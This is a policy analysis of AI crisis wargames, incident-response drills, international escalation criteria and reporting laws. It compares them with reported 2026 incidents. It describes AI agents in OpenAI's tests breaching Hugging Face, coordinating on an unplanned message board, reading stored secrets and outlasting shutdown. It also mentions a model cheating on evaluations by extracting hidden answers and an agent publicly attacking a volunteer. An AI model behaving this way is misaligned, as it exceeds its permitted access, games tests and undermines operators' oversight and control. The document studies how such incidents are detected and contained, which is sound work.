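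League and Dawson would still call a game between models a wargame, because they expect AI to take part in more and more real decisions. If a president's staff consults a model, its recommendations become part of the crisis, so officials need to know beforehand what it tends to recommend. That is a good reason to test models, ideally alongside the people who would use them, but not a reason to substitute models for those people.

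Checking a model against reality is also difficult. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so League and Dawson suggest comparing models with historical cases, human players and mathematically optimal play. Historical cases can mislead, though, because a model may already have the outcome in its training data. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game, and the model seemed to be repeating its training data. AI crises have no such history, but there is plenty of fiction and forecasting about them, and a model playing an escaped agent might draw on *AI 2027* in the same way.

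## Incident drills and written criteria for escalation

Exploratory games, whether played by people or language models, tend to end with requests for plans that nobody has written, such as a list of whom to call or a rule for when to shut down the AI system. Once a plan is written, organisers can hold a drill to test whether the people named in it can carry it out. For example, if the plan is a chain of three telephone calls from an engineer at the company to a government duty officer, the organisers can start the chain at three on a Sunday morning and time it.

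If each of the three calls gets through nine times in ten, the message reaches the government only 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). A telephone drill is easy to repeat. A chain that works in four tests out of four might still fail about half the time, by the calculation applied earlier to Robot Insurgency. If it passes an unannounced test every week for a year, the same calculation gives a reliability of at least 94 per cent.

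A drill can't show that the plan will work. In the invented Larkfield game, the company could have practised until it could suspend its model in 30 seconds, but the copy on the payment processor's server would have kept running.

### From the first alarm to the review

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents misbehave during training or testing. The agencies were the technical standards agency NIST, the cyber defence agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a *control incident* as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or human oversight of it. The AI system is the source of a control incident, rather than the target as a computer system is in an ordinary cyberattack.

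Responding to such an incident means detecting, assessing and containing it, notifying others, recovering, and reviewing what happened. Several of these steps may overlap.

Detection depends on deciding beforehand which signs should raise an alarm. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies suggest planting *canaries*, which reveal when an agent has entered areas outside its permitted range. An organiser can test detection by setting off a canary without warning and seeing who notices. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that ordinary network monitoring can miss unauthorised agent actions and changes in a model's behaviour.

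Someone then has to assess what kind of incident it is. The agencies call an action uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions falls outside the definition. Larkfield's engineers could not have known at nine in the morning whether the agent was acting uninstructed or obeying an attacker. A sensible plan would use the same opening steps for both.

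A response is most likely to stall at containment, because stopping a system may also cut off paying customers. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* describes an alert of 30 November 2026 in which CISA urged organisations to exercise their response plans regularly and to name the people authorised to contain an attack. An executive at Elastic, which sells security software, added that attackers in the company's research used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. If only the chief executive may order a shutdown, and she needs 20 minutes to join the call, the order will come too late.

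Responders must also decide how much to shut down. Isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach many connected services, so responders may also have to revoke its passwords and permissions. Wiping the machine could destroy evidence they can't recreate, since a model may behave differently the next time. The agencies therefore ask developers to preserve the model's weights and environment as far as an investigation requires. They also want shutdown policies to cover monitoring failures and tampering, as well as visible misconduct.

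Notification requires deciding whom to tell, and how much to tell them, while the facts are still uncertain. Beyond any legal duties, the agencies ask developers to share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and to inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate. They also recommend channels for outsiders to report problems to developers. Such a channel would have helped Larkfield's government team, which wanted to ask developers about overnight activity but didn't know whom to call.

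The main decision in recovery is when to restart. The agencies want developers to check that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting, and to restart only if senior leaders find the risk acceptable. A drill could put pressure on this decision by having someone call every ten minutes on behalf of an important customer.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends blameless incident investigations, because the people closest to a mistake are more likely to describe it honestly if they don't expect punishment. It also suggests regular tabletop exercises that replay past incidents and near misses, so that staff remember what they learned.

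### CISA's exercises and the playbook

In June 2024, CISA ran the US government's first exercise with private companies on responding to AI security incidents. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir took part, as did the FBI, the NSA and the Departments of Defense and Justice. They simulated a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system and worked through how their organisations would share information about it.

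CISA held the exercise to help write a plan, the AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook. Because the plan didn't exist yet, the exercise wasn't strictly a drill. Clayton Romans, a CISA official quoted in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, said the agency had learned whom to contact at the companies when an AI incident happens, and the companies had learned whom to contact in government.

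The follow-up in San Francisco was closer to a drill. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, it tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators adding AI to their systems. CISA has posted the Reston scenario for other organisations to use. It is less clear how well participants performed, because the agency's announcement, issued the day after the Reston exercise, quotes ten company representatives praising the exercise but gives no timings and describes no mistakes.

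CISA had promised the playbook by the end of 2024 and published it in January 2025. It is a voluntary guide to sharing information about AI-related cyber incidents. By late 2026 the government was writing separate guidance for agents that cause trouble on their own. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to update its general guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which is the playbook's subject. A second part, which NIST has not yet committed to writing, would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, including most of a crisis like Robot Insurgency.

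### Rehearsals inside the companies

Axios reported in October 2026 that AI companies had been gaming out a catastrophic event and the political reaction to it, but no results are public. OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises", and Anthropic declined to comment.

It is therefore unclear whether these exercises test a company's ability to respond to an incident or mainly prepare executives for hostile questions. Both are useful, but a company could spend an afternoon rehearsing what to tell Congress without finding out whether its night shift can stop a runaway agent.

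Companies have fair reasons for secrecy, since a full report would show attackers where the defences are weak. But a developer could safely publish a few figures, such as how long its staff took to suspend a model in an unannounced test. The October practices recommend drills and independent external auditors. An auditor could watch a drill and vouch for the result without publishing the details.

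### Eight criteria for going international

A plan for escalating incidents also needs a rule for which ones qualify. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for escalating from national to international handling. Their flowchart has three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries must coordinate their response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is needed.

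The researchers began with 27 considerations taken from AI regulation, incident databases and fields such as public health and finance. They kept those that recurred in several existing frameworks, mattered to the decision and were practical to judge with limited information. They left out the culprit's intent because responders rarely know it early on. The World Health Organization's rules likewise require countries to report certain diseases whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Leaving out intent seems to suit the first hours better than the American agencies' definition, which requires responders to know whether an attacker was directing the agent.

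Under the flowchart, three kinds of event lead straight to escalation, even if nobody has been hurt: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; the removal of model weights from the developer's control; and a loss of control by the developer. For other incidents, assessors consider severity on a five-level scale and effects across borders. They can also combine small incidents that share a root cause, as EU rules already require financial firms to do.

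Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten cases, most of them real incidents, asking at each step what evidence was available at the time. They rated five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. An espionage campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code qualified for escalation immediately. Sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok had to be assessed together under the rule on combining incidents, because each image alone would have scored only two or three for severity. At the peak, users produced about 6,700 of these images an hour.

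The account of the Grok case is not quite consistent. Gomez and colleagues report that the case escalated because its combined severity reached the required level four. But they also report that it didn't reach level four in any single category of harm, and that they had no way to combine harms across categories. Their case on psychological harm from chatbots has the same problem. Two of the five escalations therefore seem to rest on the researchers' judgement that the harm was severe, rather than on the severity scale.

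An autonomous coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project, and nobody could identify the agent's operator. Gomez and colleagues listed this incident under loss of control but classified it as an alert. That may well be proportionate, but loss of control by the developer is supposed to trigger escalation at once. Two governments using the flowchart would first need to agree on how much control a developer must lose before they escalate.

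The criteria also had an advantage in this test, because their designers applied them to incidents whose outcomes were already public. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently, and suggest tabletop exercises with a mix of participants as the next step.

### Larkfield on the flowchart

The invented Larkfield incident shows how the criteria might work when nobody knows the outcome. At nine in the morning, the company has a log that is missing its last 11 minutes, and it can't yet tell whether its agent's unauthorised attempt to log in at Corran, the payment processor, succeeded.

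| Criterion | Question | Larkfield's answer at 9 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Was AI a causal factor? | Yes for the login attempt, unknown for any damage |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, such as military use? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did weights get out, or did the developer lose control? | Not known |
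| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with recent incidents? | None that Larkfield knows of |
| 5. Harm | Has recognised harm occurred, and is it at level four or five? | No confirmed harm |
| 6. Spread across borders | Does containment need international coordination? | No sign of it |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Has permanent damage in one country affected others? | No |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that others share? | Perhaps |

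The last answer determines the outcome. The same model runs in 3,000 customers' systems, so the weakness may be widespread, and a cautious assessor would choose "alert". A stricter assessor would object that nobody yet knows whether Larkfield averted anything, and would choose "discard".

At three in the afternoon, Corran's staff find the copy of the agent. The answer to criterion 3 becomes yes, and the incident escalates immediately, as the flowchart requires. But the escalation comes six hours late, and the copy has already reached a bank. One remedy would be to treat criterion 3 as a yes if nobody has answered it after an hour. That would produce more false alarms, so governments would need a low-key way to receive them.

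The government team has an even bigger problem, because at nine it has no reason to think that AI is involved. It knows that card payments are failing and suspects foreign hackers, so it would stop at criterion 1 and discard the incident. Gomez and colleagues call the general problem *detection asymmetry*. Developers see most of the early signs but have the least incentive to report them, while the people who see the harm don't know what caused it. For Gomez and colleagues, this is an argument for mandatory reporting.

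### What the law would require

In the game, Larkfield's lawyer asked whether "may have entered" was enough to require a report. Under current law, it often isn't. The EU AI Act requires harm for nearly all of its "serious incidents", with a partial exception for fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues read California's SB 53 as covering stolen model weights only after death, injury or property damage.

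They find one clear exception in SB 53, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The lawyer's answer could therefore depend on why 11 minutes of Larkfield's log are missing. If the agent cut off its own log to hide what it was doing, the company might have to report it even though nobody was hurt, but it might not if the log failed by accident.

Deadlines vary too. These are the main ones described by Zhang and colleagues, with the American practices for comparison:

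| Rules | Type of incident | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| US agencies' practices of October 2026 | Control incident or near miss | Voluntary |

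The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. If Larkfield sold its model in Europe, it would probably have five days to report the breach at Corran. The government team in the game started drafting an accusation against a foreign state within hours, so a five-day legal deadline can't replace an early telephone call, though it can help investigators and hold companies to account.

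Lawmakers have also had trouble setting a threshold for harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophe partly as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Those figures are clear, but they exclude a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. The EU AI Act's criterion of "serious harm to a person's health" is harder to apply, because a developer can't easily measure such harm from its own data. Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's rules for financial firms, which use several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption lasting more than 24 hours.

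Some harms are ongoing and have no clear point at which they become an incident. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A rule that counted this as an incident would be triggered permanently, and one that required a single severe event would miss it. Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banks, which accept a normal level of fraud and react when losses exceed it. For example, a rise in the share of at-risk users to 0.1 per cent, or about 200,000 more people, could trigger a report. European officials in the FlowGPT exercises wanted a similar threshold for AI-enabled crime. One weakness of this approach is that it accepts the existing level of harm as normal. Another is that developers hold most of the data needed to measure that harm.

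### Showing plans to other people

Organisations can each have a good plan and still find that their plans conflict. Suppose Larkfield plans to suspend its model within an hour of an alarm, but a hospital that relies on the model needs four hours to switch to a backup. Each plan might pass its own drill, but together they would leave the hospital without a working system for at least three hours.

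*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry to expose coordination gaps before a crisis. An independent panel would choose the scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and point out gaps and overlaps. To discourage empty promises, participants could post bonds that they would lose if they did not act as declared.

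Mengesha argues that people hold back from costly precautions when they can't predict what others will do, citing climate experiments in which players stopped contributing to a common defence when they didn't know where the dangerous threshold was, even though they preferred to cooperate. Companies can disagree about how likely a disaster is and still tell one another how they would respond. But they may not want to, because vague plans leave them more freedom in dealing with regulators and competitors.

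Mengesha recognises that organisations might file impressive plans they can't carry out, and that the registry could create false confidence. Drills would be the obvious way to test the plans. His minimum version of the registry includes regular tabletop exercises, a set of scenarios, willing participants and someone to review the plans.

China is starting from an existing emergency system, and its national emergency plan of February 2025 mentions AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. By contrast, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, found no AI-related risk in the US National Preparedness Report. They called for formal response plans, regular drills and a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency.

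Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: preparing, watching for early signs, responding and rebuilding. In September 2025, a national standards committee applied these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues suggest measures for each phase. In the response phase, for example, a developer would suspend access to a dangerous model, and companies that rent out computing power would cut off a rogue agent's access to the hardware it needs to spread.

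The emphasis is still on preventing emergencies. Zhang and colleagues compare their main proposal, which ties safety measures to a model's dangerous capabilities, to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Crisis games are mostly about responding to emergencies. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel to Beijing, and a Chinese severity scale could help with that only if both sides understood it. Nuclear agencies share a scale for classifying accidents, so nobody has to negotiate its meaning during an emergency. The Chinese guidelines have four levels and Gomez and colleagues' scale has five, so an official who reported a "level four" incident over the hotline could easily be misunderstood.

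Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, has proposed ready-made crisis tools. These could save drafting time, but officials who first open a template during an emergency will lose some of that time working out how to use it.

### Trying the plans out

Of these plans, CISA's playbook has the clearest record of use in an exercise, because participants in San Francisco worked with a draft. The eight criteria have had a desk review by their designers. Mengesha's registry and Zhang and colleagues' measures are still proposals.

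Organisers could test the criteria without running a full crisis game. They could give Larkfield's nine o'clock log to 20 pairs of assessors, have the members of each pair work separately, and count how many pairs chose the same outcome. With three outcomes, people who picked at random would agree about a third of the time. If the assessors agreed not much more often than that, the criteria would need rewording before any government adopted them.

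The organisers could then add a clock and a second room, with the company's information in one and the government's in the other. They would measure how many minutes pass before the players in both rooms know they are dealing with the same incident.

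## The incidents of 2026 compared with the games

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack, but the two companies did not work out that the agents were OpenAI's own until 20 July.

This case and several smaller ones allow only a rough check on the games, because the real incidents were far milder than the scenarios and no published game was a forecast. For example, the theft of passwords and source code by agents does not confirm a scenario in which a cyberattack kills 26 people. It is fairer to compare what players said they would need with what responders to the real incidents turned out to lack.

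### The attack on Hugging Face

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | What people knew and did |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. On-call staff trace it to agents in a cybersecurity test and advise that the test can continue. |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal software service, and shut it down. Cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. |
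| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack and states that it has told law enforcement. It doesn't know which model was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03 UTC. Responders begin stopping the test at 17:37. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were the likely cause. |
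| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model that was mainly responsible. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports. |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the first contact to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report does. Willison worked from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August.

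The most important decision came on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, when on-call staff let the test continue even though they knew that agents were using an improvised message board and moving through the network in ways nobody had planned. A month earlier, another team at OpenAI had noticed the message board and some unauthorised internet access. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand how important the board was. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Incident escalation therefore failed within OpenAI before any government could have been involved.

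The staff had some excuse, because the test measured how well agents could hack and an alert about agents hacking would not have looked very strange. The Institute for Security and Technology's simulation opened with an ambiguous report, which made it much closer to what OpenAI faced than Robot Insurgency was.

The alert of 19 July arrived just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Responders took about five and a half hours to begin shutting down the test. During that time, the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An unannounced weekend drill might have revealed that delay with much less harm.

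### Pauses in stages

After stopping the test, OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work with the family of research models involved by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version still running. The shutdown therefore took ten days from the alert of 19 July, even though OpenAI controlled the computers and had strong reasons to hurry. Players of Robot Insurgency doubted that a government could switch off infected systems across a whole country, and OpenAI's experience supports their doubt.

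The pauses then spread to models that had not attacked anyone. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had imposed a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and delayed its next major model, Astra, which it began to release on 3 September. In late September it paused training of its most capable models again. The Associated Press linked that decision to agents that had probed US government websites, while the Press Trust of India traced it to a new incident during training on 20 September.

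In Intelligence Rising, no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. OpenAI's delay of Astra is some evidence that a real company can hold back, but it doesn't directly contradict the game's result, because Astra is not the kind of system that ends the game and some teams did pause earlier in the race. OpenAI also acted after a public embarrassment, which players with a secret project don't face.

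### What the outside investigators could check

At OpenAI's request, two staff members from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) finds that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

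The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat were outside their remit. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. It acknowledges that it made some editorial decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

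METR's report is therefore useful independent evidence of what the agents did, but not of how well OpenAI responded. The account of who saw the June alert and why they let the test continue still comes from OpenAI itself. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for deeper inquiries, which would also cover whether a developer's planned remedies address the real causes.

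### The Australian portal and the other tests

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent also got into a data portal connected with Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

OpenAI warned the government 84 days after the breach. Depending on when in August it found out, the company took 44 to 74 days to discover the breach and another 10 to 40 days to report it. Better monitoring could shorten the first delay, and a reporting rule could help shorten the second. Even ten days is twice the five that the EU's code of practice allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, although the code may not cover a case like this.

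OpenAI did much better in the Hugging Face case. It took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it to its own agents, then told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and OpenAI needed its help to understand what had happened. In the Australian case, the developer knew before the government did, a situation that players of several government games had worried about.

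Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April, according to the Anadolu Agency. Meta made a similar admission in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Some incidents arose from tests by Irregular, an outside vendor. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI treated the incidents involving Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

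Because the incidents were disclosed one at a time, it took longer to see that the problem was industry-wide. A government that had heard about the earliest case in April could have asked every developer to check its test logs before July, but only if the developer involved had known about the case by then. A vendor that tests models for several developers might spot a pattern first, so it would make sense for reporting rules to cover vendors too.

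### What players had asked for

Players of Robot Insurgency wanted to know who was behind an attack before they chose a response. Hugging Face had the same problem after its breach. The company described an autonomous agent system in its disclosure but could not establish whether a commercial or an open-weight model powered it. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still did not identify a culprit.

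The companies solved the case without a sophisticated tracing tool. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they might have made the connection on 17 July if OpenAI had asked whether its agents could be involved rather than whether its data was safe. Players in the games asked for better attribution technology, but in this case a routine for comparing evidence would have been enough.

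Players also wanted to know whether an attack was deliberate. OpenAI (2026) gave the first public explanation on 21 July, saying that the models had been looking for the solutions to their test. METR concluded on 26 August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked. Both explanations make the attack an unintended result of testing, so a government would probably have responded the same way to either. But an independent account of the motive came 37 days after the discovery of the culprit, and the committee in Robot Insurgency has a week. METR suggests a quick, narrow investigation to establish basic facts, followed by a fuller one over weeks or months. The rapid analysis team that players requested would do the quick investigation.

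The games were most clearly right about governments' dependence on developers. On 21 July, OpenAI described one of the models as a "pre-release model" more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. A week later it explained that this was a research prototype it had never intended to release. An official who read only the first statement could reasonably have feared that the model was about to reach millions of people. Dubach rightly points out that dated corrections like this one are a sign of honest reporting, but no outsider could have made the correction.

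Governments had some means of getting information themselves. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. These tools help assign responsibility afterwards, and they came more than a month after the attack. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement within days, but it couldn't tell officers whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI's July disclosure mentions its work with Hugging Face and its warning to a software vendor, but no warning to a government, though the company may have given one privately.

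Players also often asked for agreed thresholds. European officials in the FlowGPT exercises argued about when an increase in cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, and OpenAI's staff had to make a similar judgement on a smaller scale on 27 June. The company has since promised a framework that defines which behaviour requires escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised cooperation between agents. It also plans to decide who can order a pause, and is building a system that ends a test automatically if the staff on call don't answer an alert. These measures amount to the playbooks that players kept asking for, but the company turned to them only after the crisis had shown they were missing.

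OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Even if that is true, an earlier alert helps only if somebody acts on it. The June alert came two weeks before the breach and changed nothing, so the new rules on who must stop a test probably matter more than the faster warning.

Players in every run of Robot Insurgency thought that defending against AI would require AI, which proved correct, but they seem not to have foreseen that safeguards might block defenders from using it. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first had rejected its requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. It therefore used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. This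 model helped to end the crisis, whereas an open-weight model made the crisis worse in the European exercises. Defenders could test before an emergency whether the models they rely on will analyse an attack, and developers could arrange exceptions for them. OpenAI made such an exception for Hugging Face once the two were working together.

### A channel to Beijing

All four Robot Insurgency groups wished for a back channel to China. In late September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. China's foreign ministry also gave November for the next talks, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue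 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents. Players had wanted to discuss a very similar topic with Beijing.

It is less clear that any channel was working by the end of November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. On 19 November, the day of the meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details of the channel were still to be settled. China's official summary promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted no major breakthrough. None of these accounts describes a separate November session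 of the dialogue. The Shenzhen summit may have replaced it, or officials may have met without publicity.

The clearest result from Shenzhen concerned military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions by AI. This would extend the two countries' 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it is uncertain how far, because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then only of major operations. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December.

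A channel also needs a rule for when to use it, and experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different ones. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accident that shuts down a hospital. If the attack on Hugging Face had hit a Chinese company instead, Triolo's rule would have required a call to Beijing, and Chan's probably would not have.

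Even under Triolo's rule, the call might have come too late. Suppose a Chinese company had discovered the attack and found the name of an American server in its evidence. Beijing could have known on 16 July that the evidence pointed to OpenAI, four days before OpenAI did. If Chinese officials had used the channel to ask for an explanation, American officials would have had none, and might not have been believed when they said they didn't know. Triolo argues that both governments first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. That seems right, but in this case the American government would also have needed a way to make a company search its logs on the same day.

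The political conditions were much like those players had imagined. In Robot Insurgency, players worried that they would have to ask China for help while also trying to deter it. The American and Chinese governments were already combining cooperation and pressure, even without a crisis. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

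### What the games missed and exaggerated

In most of the government games, the danger comes from outside the companies that build AI. Robot Insurgency leaves the origin of its agents open, criminals are responsible in the European exercises, and Cyber Surprise begins with a Chinese system. In 2026, incidents repeatedly came from developers' own tests, including tests meant to assess how dangerous a model was before its release. In deciding whether to encourage such tests, governments must weigh what they could learn about the next model against some risk that the tests go wrong, a choice the players didn't face.

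The first people to respond also differed from those in the games. Private security teams handled most of the response in July, with lawyers and outside forensic experts. A game whose players are all cabinet officials would have started after the main decisions. It would also have left out the victim, which detected and stopped the attack and held evidence that the developer needed.

The scenarios exaggerated the damage, often on purpose. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Robot Insurgency's players faced silent agents whose aims nobody understood, whereas METR could read more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought, because OpenAI had kept them. If someone had stolen the model and run it elsewhere, investigators might have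 had far less to read, so the players' fear of an opponent they couldn't understand remains reasonable for that case.

The public record of the July attack also shows nothing like the confrontation with China that the players feared. This is only weak evidence that they were wrong, because no cabinet had to decide who was to blame while people were dying. The incidents of 2026 tested the requests that make sense at any scale, such as contacts, thresholds and independent analysis, but not electromagnetic-pulse weapons or civil defence plans.

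Hindsight makes the matches look better than they are. Players asked for so many things that some of their requests would match almost any incident. Anyone who reads about the June alert now also knows that it was the one that mattered. Organisers could reduce this problem by showing security staff who don't know the case 20 alerts from cybersecurity tests, including one based on OpenAI's 27 June alert, and asking which tests they would stop. If most of them let that test continue, better judgement alone would probably not have prevented the attack. If they stopped it along with 15 harmless tests, the organisers would have a first estimate of how many harmless tests a more cautious rule would stop.

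## Games and the speed of AI development

RAND first played Robot Insurgency in spring 2025, with a crisis set in late 2025 or early 2026. Smith and colleagues published the results, including what players had wished for, on 22 October 2025, at about the time the fictional attack was supposed to happen.

Speed causes three separate problems for games. AI advances between the design of a scenario and the publication of the results, events move quickly inside the crisis, and institutions take time to act on what a game found. Solving one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, publishing a report sooner won't help a committee that meets once a week deal with an agent that acts every few minutes.

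### How old a scenario is when its report appears

METR tracks AI progress partly through the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete 50 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version, in which the model must succeed 80 per cent of the time. Four months is a reasonable working figure for the doubling time.

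RAND played the games in its loss-of-control study between June 2025 and February 2026, and the report was online by October 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months, it had grown 16-fold (2⁴) since the first games and fourfold (2²) since the last. The same calculation works for RAND's other reports, including RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games*:

| Report | Games played | Online by | Growth since first game | Growth since last game |
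|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | About April to June 2025 | October 2025 | 3-fold | 2-fold |
| European games | October 2025 to February 2026 | October 2026 | 8-fold | 4-fold |
| Loss of control | June 2025 to February 2026 | October 2026 | 16-fold | 4-fold |
| Societal Warfare | June 2025 to April 2026 | October 2026 | 16-fold | 3-fold |
| Economic and societal impacts | April 2025 to May 2026 | November 2026 | 27-fold | 3-fold |

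Some of these reports may have appeared earlier than the month shown, which would make the growth smaller. The table also shows that although pooling many games gives RAND more evidence, the first group's scenario is already old by the time the last group has played.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. With a doubling time of 89 days, the 16-fold growth becomes 44-fold, and with one of seven months it becomes fivefold. It is also getting harder to tell which doubling time is right. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimate depended on how METR treated cheating, which it detected more often than in any other public model it had tested the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) again warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities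 are improving rapidly* that capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

METR also spent August to October inside Anthropic, studying its internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it is two, an eight-month wait for a report now covers as much progress as 16 months did before, and the full range gives 10 to 24 months. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

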